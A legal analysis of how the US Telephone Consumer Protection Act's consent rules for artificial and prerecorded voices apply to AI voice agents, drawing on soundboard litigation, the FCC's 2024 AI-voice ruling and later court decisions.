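# Prior consent for automated marketing calls as a model for AI voice agents, and the limits of do-not-call registries

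## How US law controls automated marketing calls, and what an AI voice agent is

The *Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (TCPA), 47 U.S.C. § 227, is the US federal law that regulates automated and unwanted telephone calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) writes the detailed rules under it. A business generally needs a person's agreement before calling them with a recorded or synthetic voice (an opt-in rule), but its live salespeople may call people until they object (an opt-out rule).

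An AI voice agent is software that holds a spoken telephone conversation and composes its replies with a language model or a speech model. Its voice is synthetic, but it can converse much as a salesperson would, so it does not fit neatly with either recorded messages or live sales calls. Congress was not considering such software in 1991, when the machines at issue were automatic diallers that played recorded messages.

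Americans received 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, or about 13 each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). The term "robocall" usually covers any call that uses an autodialer or a machine voice, including pharmacy reminders, school closure notices, sales pitches and fraud.

### Consent for machines, objection for people

Section 227(b), in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, makes it unlawful to call a cellphone with an autodialer or "an artificial or prerecorded voice" except in an emergency or with the person's "prior express consent". The same ban applies to calls to hospital rooms and emergency lines. On home lines it covers artificial and prerecorded voices but not autodialers, and the FCC may exempt some kinds of call. Congress never defined an artificial or prerecorded voice.

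The wording of the two bans also differs, as the cellphone ban covers "any call" with a machine voice, while the home-line ban covers a machine voice used "to deliver a message". This hardly mattered when every machine call was a recording, but a seller could now argue that an agent which mostly asks and answers questions is not delivering a message. The argument looks weak, since a sales pitch delivered in pieces is still a message.

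Section 227(c) covers sales calls generally, including live ones. Congress used it to tell the FCC to protect home subscribers from solicitations "to which they object", and allowed a single national database of the objectors' numbers. This led in 2003 to the National Do Not Call Registry, the federal list of numbers that telemarketers may not call, subject to exemptions. Complying with section 227(c) does not excuse a breach of 227(b), so a business cannot defend a machine-voice call by showing that the number was not on the registry.

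The two tracks resemble two separate bills. The Senate bill, S. 1462, banned machine-voice calls to homes without consent and did not restrict live sales calls. The House bill, H.R. 1304, covered telemarketing as a whole and relied on people to object. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Telephone Advertising Consumer Rights Act* (1991) described the bill's purpose as stopping solicitations, by a salesperson or a recorded message player, to people who had objected to them. Much of section 227(c) repeats the House text almost word for word, while 227(b) contains the Senate's consent rule for homes. Congress therefore chose opt-in for machine sales calls to homes even though the House bill offered an opt-out model.

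### Why machine voices got the stricter rule

The Act opens with fifteen findings. The first nine, which also appear in the House bill, concern telemarketing in general. Congress found that more than 300,000 solicitors called over 18 million Americans every day, and that telephone sales had reached $435 billion in 1990, more than four times the 1984 figure. Congress first addressed machines in the tenth finding, which states that home subscribers considered automated or prerecorded calls a nuisance and an invasion of privacy, "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message". It also found that technology for avoiding the calls was expensive, not available everywhere, or a burden on the consumer. It concluded that a ban, with exceptions for consent and emergencies, was "the only effective means" of protecting people.

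These findings show that the calls were numerous and a nuisance, but not why a recording is worse than a salesperson. The Senate Commerce Committee's report on the Senate bill, *Automated Telephone Consumer Protection Act* (1991), makes that argument.

Cost was part of the reason. Long-distance rates had fallen by over 40 percent in a few years, and recorded message players made telemarketing even cheaper. Each machine could dial up to 1,000 numbers a day, while solicitors in general averaged about 60 calls a day each, based on the House committee's figures. The committee also observed that a recording carried the company's message to every customer without the normal cost of human intervention.

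Actual use was well below that capacity. By the Senate committee's figures, about 180,000 solicitors used the machines to call 7 million people a day, or about 39 people per solicitor. The committee was legislating for the machines' capacity at least as much as for their actual use. Later call volumes support its concern about growth. Robocalls ran at nearly 140 million a day in April 2026, although that figure counts calls of every kind and is not strictly comparable.

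The machines also could not respond to a refusal. The Senate committee wrote that automated calls "cannot interact with the customer except in preprogrammed ways". People complained that they could not tell the machine to get off the line, even in an emergency. Hanging up did not always work either. A salesperson would hear the click and disconnect, but a machine had to wait up to 32 seconds for a signal from the telephone network. Even with the bill's five-second limit on disconnection, a household could lose its line for 37 seconds.

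Steve Hamm, who ran South Carolina's consumer affairs department, testified that people wished they could slam the phone down on a live human being, so that the organisation would understand how angry they were. The committee listed this among its reasons for treating automated calls more strictly than live ones.

The case for regulating automated sales calls differently from live ones rests mainly on cost and on the machine's inability to respond. Public dislike alone would not have justified the distinction, because people disliked both kinds of call almost equally. In a September 1990 Roper Organization survey of 2,000 adults, which the House committee cited, 70 percent found sales calls from a computer very annoying, and 67 percent said the same of sales calls from people.

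The cost argument still applies to AI voice agents and is probably stronger, because software can now hold the conversation that used to need a salesperson. The argument about refusals is weaker, because suitable software can recognise "take me off your list", record the request and hang up. The FCC had already fixed part of this problem in 2012, when it required an automated opt-out in every prerecorded sales call. Hamm's complaint still applies in a different form. The software may detect anger in a person's words and change its reply, but people at the company may never learn that the person was angry.

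### Which calls need which consent

Prior express consent began as a fairly loose standard. The Senate bill originally required it in writing, but the committee removed that requirement because people who order goods by telephone may want to agree, during that call, to a computer calling them when the goods are ready. The committee also thought a live employee could start a call, ask whether the person would listen to a recorded or computerised message, and switch to the message if they agreed.

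The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2012) tightened the standard for sales calls by requiring written consent, after thousands of complaints had kept coming in. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has its own telemarketing rule, had moved to written consent in 2008, and Congress had told the FCC to make its rules as consistent as possible with the FTC's. The FCC reasoned that signing is a conspicuous act and leaves a record others can check. If a person denies having agreed, the telemarketer must prove the consent. The FCC also abolished an exemption that had let businesses make prerecorded sales calls to their own customers at home without consent.

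The FCC kept the looser standard for informational calls, meaning calls with no advertising or telemarketing. It did not want to impede calls that people wanted, such as bank fraud alerts and school closure notices.

The table shows the rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Delivery restrictions* as of July 2026. The column for live callers applies only if the business does not use an autodialer.

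| Call | Live person | Artificial or prerecorded voice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telemarketing, cellphone | No consent needed until the person opts out, through the national registry or by telling the company | Prior express written consent |
| Telemarketing, home line | No consent needed until the person opts out, through the national registry or by telling the company | Prior express written consent |
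| Informational, cellphone | No consent needed | Prior express consent, oral or written |
| Informational, home line | No consent needed | None for up to three calls in 30 days; beyond that, prior express consent, oral or written |

Emergency calls need no consent anywhere in the table. Nonprofits and health-care callers have easier terms. Delivery companies and banks may make certain short machine-voice calls, such as parcel notices and fraud warnings, to cellphones without consent if the call is free to the recipient. The three-call limit on home lines is fairly recent. In December 2022, the FCC decided that callers could get consent to exceed it either orally or in writing.

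Prior express written consent must be a document that carries the person's signature, which can be electronic, and the number the seller may call. It must clearly disclose that the person is authorising sales calls by autodialer or machine voice, and that they need not sign in order to buy anything.

The written consent requirement no longer applies everywhere. On 25 February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control of Texas* that the FCC had no authority to require written consent for prerecorded sales calls (Maatman, Riley and Garippo, *The Fifth Circuit Green Lights Oral Consent Under The TCPA*, 2026). Consent to such calls may therefore be oral in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, the states in that circuit, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Fifth Circuit Holds TCPA Does Not Require Prior Express Written Consent*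 (2026). The FCC adopted the requirement in 2012, so Maatman and colleagues seem to overstate the ruling when they write that it reverses decades of precedent.

The Fifth Circuit could depart from the FCC's interpretation because the Supreme Court had held in 2025 that FCC interpretations of the TCPA do not bind courts. The Senate committee's decision to drop the writing requirement supports the Fifth Circuit's reading. The FCC had reasoned that, because the statute does not specify the form of consent, the agency could choose it.

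In *Best Practices in Today's Fast-Changing TCPA Environment*, a guide for lawyers who represent consumers, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) argues that the court misunderstood the rule it struck down. The FCC had said in 2012 that a keypress or a voice recording could count as written consent if it met the federal law on electronic signatures. If NCLC is right, businesses could already take consent by voice, and *Bradford* only frees them from the signature and disclosure requirements, including having to tell customers that they can refuse consent and still buy. Businesses must still prove that the person agreed.

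### Damages, and what remains of the autodialer

Under section 227(b), a person can sue over a single unlawful call and recover actual losses or $500 per violation, whichever is greater. A court may raise the award to as much as $1,500 per violation if the caller acted wilfully or knowingly. A 1991 calling machine making its maximum of 1,000 calls a day, all unlawful, would have exposed its owner to $500,000 in damages each day.

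Section 227(c) exposes callers to less liability. A person can sue only after receiving more than one unlawful call from the same business within twelve months, and the award is *up to* $500 per violation, which can again be tripled. A business also has a defence if it set up reasonable procedures to prevent such calls and followed them with due care. Section 227(b) has no equivalent defence. Calls made by software therefore carry more legal risk per call than calls made by salespeople, as well as a stricter consent requirement.

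Private lawsuits matter because public enforcement brings in little money. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FCC and the Department of Justice collected none of the robocall penalties imposed during 2023. The FCC cannot go to court to collect its own fines, so it refers cases to the Department. It referred nine between January 2018 and November 2023, and the Department actively pursued two.

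In *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held that equipment is an autodialer only if it can store or produce telephone numbers using a random or sequential number generator, which excludes systems that only dial from a stored list. Marketing campaigns commonly call from lists of customers or prospects, so section 227(b) now applies to most of them only if they use an artificial or prerecorded voice.

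### How an AI voice agent works

Suppose a roofing company uses an agent to call homeowners. In a common design, three programs run in a chain.

1. **Speech recognition.** Audio arrives from the telephone network in slices of a fraction of a second. A recognition model converts it to text as it comes in, while a detector estimates whether the person has finished speaking. This is harder than it sounds, because people pause in the middle of sentences. If the detector fires too early the agent interrupts, and if it fires too late there is dead air.
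2. **Language model.** The new text goes to a language model together with the company's written instructions and the conversation so far. The model generates a reply one small piece of text at a time. It can also issue commands to other software, for instance to book a visit, transfer the call to an employee, or add a number to the company's do-not-call list.
3. **Speech synthesis.** A synthesis model turns the reply into audio, often starting on the first words before the language model has produced the last ones. If the person talks over the agent, the system cuts the audio and goes back to recognition.

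Other agents use a single speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio and produces audio with no written transcript in between. Its reply may therefore depend not only on the person's words but also on their tone, hesitation and laughter, most of which a transcript would lose.

In both designs, the agent can generate its reply during the call, so "prerecorded" describes its voice poorly. The relevant legal term is instead "artificial," which the FCC has applied to AI-generated voices since 2024.

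For a refusal to take effect, the speech recognition model must transcribe the words correctly, the language model must treat them as a request to stop, and the command that adds the number to the do-not-call list must run. If only the last step fails, the agent may tell the person that the calls will end, but the company will have no record of the request.

### Adapting within a call, from stored data and across calls

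People often say that an AI agent "learns" during a call, which runs together several things that matter separately for consent. A simple formula helps. The model produces its reply at turn *t* by sampling from

p_θ(reply_t | I, D, H_t)

where *I* is the company's instructions, *D* is whatever stored data about this person the company has supplied, and *H_t* is the conversation up to that point. The subscript θ stands for the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training fixed before the company put the model into service.

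**In-call adaptation** is a change in what the agent says, or how it says it, in response to what the person has said so far in the call. Only *H_t* changes, while the model's weights stay the same. If the person says that she rents the house, her statement becomes part of the input to every later reply, and the agent may drop the sales pitch and ask for the landlord's name. Deployed models normally keep their weights fixed, partly because one set of weights serves many calls at once and partly because changing them takes a separate training run. Researchers have built models that update their weights while in use, but telephone agents don't normally work this way.

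Even with fixed weights, an agent can adapt meaningfully within one call by trying a different argument, slowing down for someone who sounds confused, or offering a discount at the first sign of doubt. Good salespeople do the same, and Congress left them under the opt-out rule, which is a reason to treat an adaptive agent more like a salesperson than like a recording. The cost argument of 1991 supports the opposite view, because a company has only so many good salespeople but can run an agent on thousands of lines at once.

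**Personalisation from stored data** works through *D*. The roofing company might supply the age of the house, past purchases, or a note that the owner complained about price last year. Marketers were already doing this in 1991, when the House committee described databases with personal and lifestyle data on as many as 50 or 60 million people, and software for matching a product to the customers most likely to buy it. Congress knew of these practices and did not make consent depend on them. An agent adds the ability to use the whole file in every reply, where a salesperson would have glanced at a screen.

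**Learning across calls** means using recordings or outcomes of past calls to change how the agent handles later ones. The company might train the model further on calls that ended in a sale, which changes θ. Or it might leave the weights alone, compare two opening lines over a few thousand calls, and put the better one into *I*. Either way, what one person said affects how the agent speaks to somebody else. A note saved from Monday's call and loaded for Thursday's call to the same person is both learning across calls and personalisation.

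Hanging up stops an AI voice agent from adapting to the person during the call, but it does not affect a recording that the company has already kept for training. The FCC's consent form does not address such recordings either. A person who signs it authorises a named seller to make sales calls to a given number with an autodialer or a machine voice. The disclosure required by the TCPA's consent rule does not cover the stored data used for the call or the later use of the person's answers, though laws on recording and privacy may fill part of that gap.

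How well the 1991 rule suits a particular kind of call depends on what triggers the rule, which could be the sound of the voice, the lack of a human in control of it, or the way the equipment picks numbers. It also depends on whether the person agreed to anything beyond receiving the call, and on how they can make it stop, both while the agent is talking and afterwards.

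## Soundboard calls: recorded clips played by a human operator

Soundboard technology, also called avatar technology, lets a telemarketer hold a conversation by playing recorded clips. The operator listens to the person called, presses a key to play a reply, and can break in with their own voice. Because the operator chooses clips in response to what the person says, soundboard is the closest earlier technology to an AI voice agent. Between 2009 and 2020, two agencies and several courts considered whether such calls need consent.

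### How the calls worked

The best-documented campaign was run in 2016 by Yodel Technologies, a Florida telemarketer, for NorthStar Alarm Services, which sold home security systems. *Braver v. NorthStar Alarm Services, LLC* (2019), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma, describes it in detail. A computer dialled each number and, if someone answered, passed the call to an operator in India, who pressed buttons to play the clips in the order set by a script. In the opening clip, "Amy", "Joe" or "Billy" claimed to be a security adviser and asked whether the person could hear. Later clips mentioned false alarms in the neighbourhood and mass shootings, asked whether the person owned the home, and described a touch-screen alarm system. Yodel either transferred interested people to NorthStar's salespeople or passed on their details for a call back.

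Operators also had "response keys" for short conversational replies. The Cato Institute lists "I understand", "exactly" and "yeah" among them, along with a clip stating that the agent was a real person using recordings.

The D.C. Circuit's *Soundboard Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) sets out several reasons the industry's trade body gave for using the technology. The association said that recordings delivered disclaimers accurately and that call centres could employ people whom customers would otherwise struggle to understand because of an accent or a disability. It also said that soundboard cut costs because one operator could take part in several calls at once.

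Cost seems to have been the main reason call centres used soundboard. In 2016 a trade-group representative told FTC staff that no call centre would use it if each operator could handle only one call at a time, because the equipment would not pay for itself. If the main reason had been operators' accents or disabilities, some call centres would have wanted it even with that limit.

### The FTC's change of position

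The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule requires a written agreement before a sales call that "delivers a prerecorded message". When the FTC adopted that requirement in 2008, it had already considered recordings that respond to the listener, and concluded that a reasonable consumer would find them coercive or abusive. Call Assistant, a soundboard company, then asked FTC staff whether the requirement covered its calls, telling them that its operators heard every word the person spoke and could interrupt any recording.

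On 11 September 2009 Lois Greisman, an associate director at the FTC, replied that the rule did not prohibit the calls. She wrote that the FTC had wanted to stop businesses from turning the telephone into a one-way device for advertising, whereas in a soundboard call a live agent controlled "the content and continuity of what is said". Her letter was informal staff advice and depended on the facts supplied by Call Assistant, which had not mentioned that an operator might run several calls at once.

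People then complained that the recorded replies did not fit their questions, that no human spoke when they asked for one, and that some calls ended when they asked a question. Staff also found that some companies routinely had operators hold several conversations at once, and that these companies were using the 2009 letter as a defence when consumers sued them. On 10 November 2016 Greisman revoked the letter, effective 12 May 2017.

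She reasoned that the clips were prerecorded messages, so the calls fell within the plain words of the rule. She also said that staff had accepted soundboard in 2009 as a substitute for the operator's own voice, but nobody can hold separate conversations with several people at once in their own voice.

Staff considered but rejected allowing soundboard calls if each operator handled one call at a time. *In Opposition to the Petition for Declaratory Ruling Filed by Yodel Technologies* (Saunders and Carter, 2019), comments for a coalition of consumer groups, quotes their reasoning. An operator could still play a recorded offer, wait for a "yes" and transfer the call to a seller, and the person answering could not tell this from an ordinary robocall. This is a good reason not to exempt all one-to-one soundboard calls, but a weaker one for restricting real conversations with an attentive operator.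 To justify restricting those, the staff relied almost entirely on the wording of the rule.

The Soundboard Association sued, and a federal district court sided with the FTC in 2017. On 27 April 2018 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated that decision and dismissed the case. It held that a staff letter is not a final agency decision, so the association could not challenge it in court. Judge Millett dissented. The court did not decide whether a soundboard call delivers a prerecorded message, although it observed that having one operator run several calls at once might have broken the rule even as staff interpreted it in 2009.

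### Braver v. NorthStar

Robert Braver received one of Yodel's calls on his home line on 26 August 2016 and sued both companies under the TCPA. The companies conceded that the calls were telemarketing and that Yodel had not obtained consent. Their main defence was that the calls did not "deliver a message", the phrase section 227(b) uses for calls to home lines. They argued that "a message" meant a single recording, not several clips played interactively, and that the phrase implied a call without human interaction.

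The court rejected this argument on 16 July 2019. In federal statutes the singular normally includes the plural, and the judge noted that if someone asks whether there was a thunderstorm yesterday, the answer is yes even if there were two. Nothing in section 227(b) limits it to calls without human interaction. An AI company that argued its agent was conversing rather than delivering a message would face the same objections.

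NorthStar also cited the Senate committee's 1991 complaint that machines could interact only in preprogrammed ways, and argued that soundboard had solved this problem. In response, the judge pointed to the recording of Braver's call. When Braver asked twice which company was calling, the operator played clips asking whether he was a US citizen and then whether his home had at least two bedrooms. When he said that he didn't understand the point about false alarms, the recorded voice replied "That's fine" and asked whether he had a security system.

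These facts were unusually bad for the industry, but under the court's reading of the statute, Yodel would have lost even if its operators had answered every question well.

Yodel made 77,912,856 calls for NorthStar, which gained about 150 customers, or one for every 519,000 calls. NorthStar called the campaign a "colossal failure". The class action covered only 252,765 of the calls, after Braver's expert removed any in which a recording might not have played. Damages of $500 per call would have totaled about $126 million. The court held NorthStar liable for Yodel's calls, partly because NorthStar had reviewed the script and chosen the areas to call, even though Yodel had assured it that the calls were legal. NorthStar settled for $1.85 million, according to Orrick (2021), or about $7 for each call in the class action.

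### The FCC's ruling of December 2020

Both companies also petitioned the FCC. Yodel stressed in its petition, which the National Law Review quotes, that a live operator was available on every call, so nobody had to listen to an uninterrupted recording with no way to say the call was unwanted. *FCC Solicits Comments on NorthStar Soundboard Technology Petition* reports that NorthStar asked the FCC to exempt operators who handled one call at a time if it would not exempt soundboard altogether.

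Yodel had a reasonable point about refusals. An operator who hears "stop calling me" can act on it, which a 1991 message player could not do. But an operator running several calls at once may not be listening.

Saunders and Carter replied that the operator's role was irrelevant because the clips were recorded in advance and together made up one message, the sales pitch. They also cited the Senate committee's remark that a live caller could ask permission *before* switching to a recording. If the committee had thought a human on the line was enough, the caller would not have needed to ask.

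On 18 December 2020 the FCC's Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau denied both petitions without a vote of the commissioners (*Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Denies TCPA Petitions from NorthStar Alarm and Yodel Technologies*). It found that "soundboard callers use a prerecorded voice to deliver a message" (quoted in JD Supra) and that they need consent even if a live agent controls the recording. Mintz (2021) noted that the ruling discussed only home lines. The industry's main argument would be harder to make for cellphones because the ban on calls to them is worded differently.

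Courts no longer have to follow the FCC's interpretation, so court decisions matter more. Several favour consumers, but they are not entirely independent of one another. In *Black v. Impression Interactive* (2022), an Illinois federal court admitted that it was "unfamiliar with 'soundboard technology'" and relied on *Braver* and one other decision, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Callers Beware*.

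Yodel kept making soundboard calls despite the rulings. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) alleges that it made more than 1.4 billion calls between January 2018 and May 2021, using soundboard in all or a substantial share of them. Over 500 million of the calls went to numbers on the National Do Not Call Registry. Yodel relied on consent bought from lead generators, and the FTC considered that consent a sham. According to the complaint, clips such as "Sounds great right?" made people think they were talking to a live human.

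Yodel and its owner accepted a permanent ban on telemarketing in the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief*, without admitting or denying the allegations. They also agreed to a $1 million penalty, of which they had to pay $400,000, or less than three hundredths of a cent per call, if their financial statements were accurate.

### Calls that a human begins

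Yodel's calls opened with a recording. Some later decisions suggest this matters, because the home-line ban applies to a business that "initiates" a call using a machine voice. In *Moore v. Farmers Group*, a live operator called a man and tried to transfer him, and a recording then announced that his number was on the do-not-call list and should not be transferred. An Illinois federal court held on 20 October 2025 that this did not violate the TCPA, according to a case summary by the law firm Burr & Forman.

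The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has also limited such claims to how a call begins. In a passage that Greenspoon Marder quotes, the court reasoned that a ban on any use of a recorded voice during a call would cover hold music only if it had vocals.

The hold-music problem is real, but this reading creates a loophole. A company could pay people to say hello and then hand each call to a soundboard or an AI agent. The Senate committee's remark about asking first supports a stricter reading. Still, even a brief human greeting would require some labour on every call.

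### How far the comparison holds for AI agents

An AI voice agent is less like a live salesperson than soundboard is in one respect, and more like one in another.

| | Soundboard | AI voice agent | Live salesperson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses each line | Human operator | Software | Salesperson |
| When the wording is fixed | Before the call | Usually during the call | During the call |
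| Voice the person hears | Recorded | Synthetic | The salesperson's own |
| Calls at once per worker | Often several | No worker needed | One |

The soundboard rulings make it hard to argue that an AI agent is exempt from the consent rule because it responds to people. In soundboard calls, a human chose clips in response to what people said, and the calls still needed consent. However, the court and the FCC's bureau required consent because the clips were *prerecorded*, so the argument for applying the rule to AI agents has to rest on the word "artificial" instead.

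*Braver* does little to clarify the word "artificial." NorthStar warned that a ruling against it would also apply to a disabled telemarketer who spoke through a voice generator. The judge replied that the case involved a prerecorded voice, not an artificial one, and that the example was too remote from the facts. Like the telemarketer in that example, an AI agent speaks new words in a synthetic voice, but no human composes them. The FCC addressed the question in 2024, when it refused to exempt AI presented as equivalent to a live agent.

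The FTC's 2009 letter shows why people might still disagree about the policy. Greisman wrote that the rule covered recorded calls that did not allow interaction "in a manner virtually indistinguishable from calls conducted by live operators". She also relied on the presence of a live agent who controlled the conversation. In soundboard calls, the quality of the interaction depended on that agent, but a capable AI agent can converse without a human operator.

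If the consent rule is meant to spare people from voices that don't respond to them, there is a fair case for treating a good AI agent like a salesperson. Most of the complaints that FTC staff received after 2009 were about poor replies, which better software could largely fix. But the staff also objected to operators holding several conversations at once, and AI agents make that problem much worse. This objection seems more important for a consent rule because it concerns how many people a company can afford to interrupt, however pleasant each call is.

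Calls made by AI agents are also harder to review in advance than soundboard calls. With soundboard, NorthStar could listen to sample clips and review a script before the campaign began. A company using an AI agent can set the wording of its disclaimers, but it cannot check every sentence beforehand when the software composes replies during the call.

In 2019, Yodel was already advertising that its soundboard "leverages Artificial Intelligence to surface the best responses", according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Prolific robocaller Yodel Technologies seeks exemption* (2019). If the software had chosen the clips without an operator, the calls would still have used a prerecorded voice and needed consent. It would be odd if a company could then avoid the requirement by replacing the clips with synthetic speech, since the calls would still have no human operator.

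## The 2024 ruling that AI voices are artificial, and later challenges to it

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call that used an AI clone of President Joe Biden's voice. The message urged them to save their votes for November and warned that voting in the primary would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump again. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, the false caller ID showed a number associated with Kathleen Sullivan, a former state Democratic leader who chaired a group asking voters to write in Biden's name.

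Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the calls, and Lingo Telecom had carried them. ExecutiveGov reports that the FCC proposed fines of $6 million for Kramer and $2 million for Lingo. Lingo settled for $1 million in August 2024, and the FCC confirmed Kramer's fine in full a month later. In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

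The FCC fined Kramer for the false caller ID, not for the AI voice. It did not need a new ruling on AI to object to the voice, because everyone heard the same recording, which counts as a "prerecorded voice" however Kramer produced it. Recorded political calls need consent on cellphones but not on landlines, according to the FCC's *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules Consumer Guide*. Because the Biden call was a recording, it did not raise the harder question of whether the consent rule covers software that composes its replies during the call.

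### What the FCC decided in February 2024

The FCC opened an inquiry into AI calls in November 2023 and issued its ruling on 8 February 2024, 18 days after the Biden call. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) confirmed that the TCPA's restrictions on an artificial or prerecorded voice cover "current AI technologies that generate human voices". AI calls therefore need the same consent as recorded ones. The caller must also identify itself at the start and, in a sales call, offer a way to opt out. The ruling took effect the day it was released.

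The ruling is four pages long, and its main legal argument is one sentence. The FCC wrote that AI voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them". A footnote cites *Trim v. Reward Zone*, a 2023 decision in which the Ninth Circuit described an artificial voice as including "a sound resembling a human voice that is originated by artificial intelligence". That description settled nothing about AI calls, because *Trim* concerned three promotional text messages, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Ninth Circuit rules text messages not prerecorded voice messages under TCPA* (2023).

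The FCC also refused to exempt technologies that "purport to provide the equivalent of a live agent", relying on its 2020 soundboard ruling. That ruling required consent even when a human operator chose the recordings, so the FCC saw no reason to exempt calls in which AI simulated the person speaking.

The commissioners accepted that some AI calls are neither deceptive nor annoying. They answered that people who want those calls can consent to them. This is a reasonable defence of opt-in, but it applies equally well to calls from human salespeople, which Congress allowed unless people opt out.

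Perkins Coie, a law firm, noted that the FCC "left the door open a crack" by limiting its decision to *current* AI technologies (Perkins Coie). A company might argue that the speech-to-speech models of 2026 are not the technology the FCC considered in 2024, but this seems unlikely to succeed. The FCC's 2023 inquiry included software "interacting with consumers as though they were live human callers" among current uses of AI. The FCC's reason for calling AI voices artificial also does not depend on how well the software converses, since even a better model is not a person speaking.

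The FCC did not discuss live salespeople whose voices pass through software that changes their accents. This case is harder because a person is speaking, but the sound that reaches the listener is partly or wholly synthetic.

The ruling faced little opposition when the FCC adopted it, and the FCC wrote that "[n]o commenter opposes these conclusions." Much of the FCC's policy reasoning concerned voice cloning, which can persuade someone that a relative is in trouble and needs money. That is a strong reason to restrict impersonation, but it has little bearing on a roofing company's AI agent that uses an invented voice and gives the company's real name.

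### McLaughlin v. McKesson and the authority of FCC rulings

Until June 2025, many federal courts would have treated the 2024 ruling as binding. The Hobbs Act gives federal appeals courts exclusive power to review FCC orders and normally allows 60 days to challenge one. Many courts took this to mean that a district judge hearing an ordinary lawsuit could not disagree with the FCC's interpretation of the TCPA.

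The Supreme Court rejected that view by six votes to three in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson Corp.* (2025). The case concerned unsolicited fax advertisements, which the TCPA also restricts. While the case was pending, the FCC decided that the restriction did not cover faxes received through an online service. The trial court considered itself bound by that decision and removed many recipients from the class action. The Supreme Court held that district courts must interpret the statute themselves, giving the agency's view appropriate respect without being bound by it.

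In *McLaughlin* the plaintiff gained from the right to dispute the FCC's interpretation, which had favoured the business, but defendants can use the same right. On 17 February 2026 a federal court in Georgia dismissed a claim over marketing texts sent to numbers on the National Do Not Call Registry. Hogan Lovells' *District courts increasingly divided on whether the TCPA allows Do-Not-Call claims* describes the ruling as one of a growing number that reject the argument that a text is a "telephone call" under the statute's do-not-call provisions.

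Courts may also agree with the FCC without deferring to it. In *Howard v. Republican National Committee* (2026), the Ninth Circuit independently concluded that a text is a "call" under section 227(b). The 2024 ruling on AI voices now helps a plaintiff mainly if a court finds its interpretation convincing.

### Does "artificial" cover a conversational agent?

Congress did not define "artificial", so a court would begin with what "artificial voice" ordinarily meant in 1991. In *Trim*, the Ninth Circuit found that "voice" then meant a sound formed in the human larynx. An artificial voice would be a manufactured imitation of that sound, which describes synthetic speech well. Synthetic speech already existed in 1991, as companies had been selling speech synthesisers since the 1980s.

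The phrase "artificial *or* prerecorded" also helps plaintiffs. Courts generally try to interpret a statute so that none of its words is redundant. If a voice had to be recorded in advance to count as artificial, "artificial" would add nothing to "prerecorded". The word most naturally covers a machine voice speaking words that nobody recorded, which is what an AI agent produces.

A company would do better to argue from the purpose of the law, since a good agent can respond to people in ways that the machines of 1991 could not. It could also point out that the FCC's test might cover a person who cannot speak and types each sentence into a voice generator, the example NorthStar raised in *Braver*.

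The second point is a real difficulty for the literal reading, although a court could distinguish a person who composes every sentence from a company that leaves the conversation to software. The first is weaker because Congress did not make the ban depend on how well a machine converses. In *Howard*, the Ninth Circuit described the law's purpose as preventing the nuisance of hearing a machine voice "rather than the voice of a live person", and even a fluent AI agent is not a live person. The statute therefore probably covers AI agents even without the FCC's ruling.

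Few courts have ruled on AI-voiced calls so far, and the best-known case does not test whether an AI voice is artificial. The League of Women Voters and several individuals sued over the Biden calls. On 26 March 2025 the New Hampshire court refused to dismiss their TCPA claims against two companies involved, Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation. According to the National Law Review, the companies argued that they had not initiated the calls and that political calls to landlines did not need consent. Neither argument depended on the status of AI voices, and the message was a recording anyway.

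Some newer lawsuits are about marketing. Inman's *Class action accuses lender of unsolicited AI-generated cold calls* (2026) reports a complaint alleging that Mortgage One Funding called people's cellphones with an artificial or prerecorded voice to promote refinancing, without their written consent. In *Finley*, a man alleges that a company he had never dealt with sent him at least five AI-generated voice messages about health-care services that were meant for someone else (Klein Moynihan Turco). If the messages in *Finley* were recordings, the court may not need to decide what "artificial" means there either.

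### Howard v. Republican National Committee

Even if an AI voice is artificial, section 227(b) applies only to a business that "makes" or "initiates" a call using it. *Howard* concerns the meaning of those verbs. In October 2020 the Republican National Committee (RNC) sent Jacob Howard of Arizona a text message with a video of Ivanka Trump. The video downloaded to his phone automatically but did not play unless he tapped it. Howard sued under the TCPA, and the Ninth Circuit ruled against him 2–1 on 13 January 2026.

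Judge Daniel Collins, writing for the majority, accepted that the text was a call and that the video contained an artificial or prerecorded voice. But he read "make" and "initiate" as referring to how a call begins. Because the phrase "using an artificial or prerecorded voice" modifies those verbs, he concluded that the law restricts machine voices only at the start of a call. The RNC's text arrived as written words and a silent video, and Howard would hear the voice only if he chose to.

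Collins also wrote that a telephone call does not violate the statute if a live caller asks whether someone is willing to hear a recorded message or complete an automated survey. *“You Had Me at Hello”–Not at Playback* (Backman and Taub, 2026) describes *Howard* as apparently the first federal appellate decision to draw this line so clearly.

Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented. She argued that the majority had in effect replaced "make any call" with "begin any call", and that only Congress could make that change. She also cited *Loyhayem*, a 2021 case about a prerecorded voicemail, in which the same court held that the statute covers "any call" regardless of content. Collins replied that *Loyhayem* concerned the subject of a message, not the way a call began. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had filed a brief in the case, accused the majority of inventing an exemption (*Divided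 Ninth Circuit Panel Invents “Choose to Listen” Exemption*, 2026).

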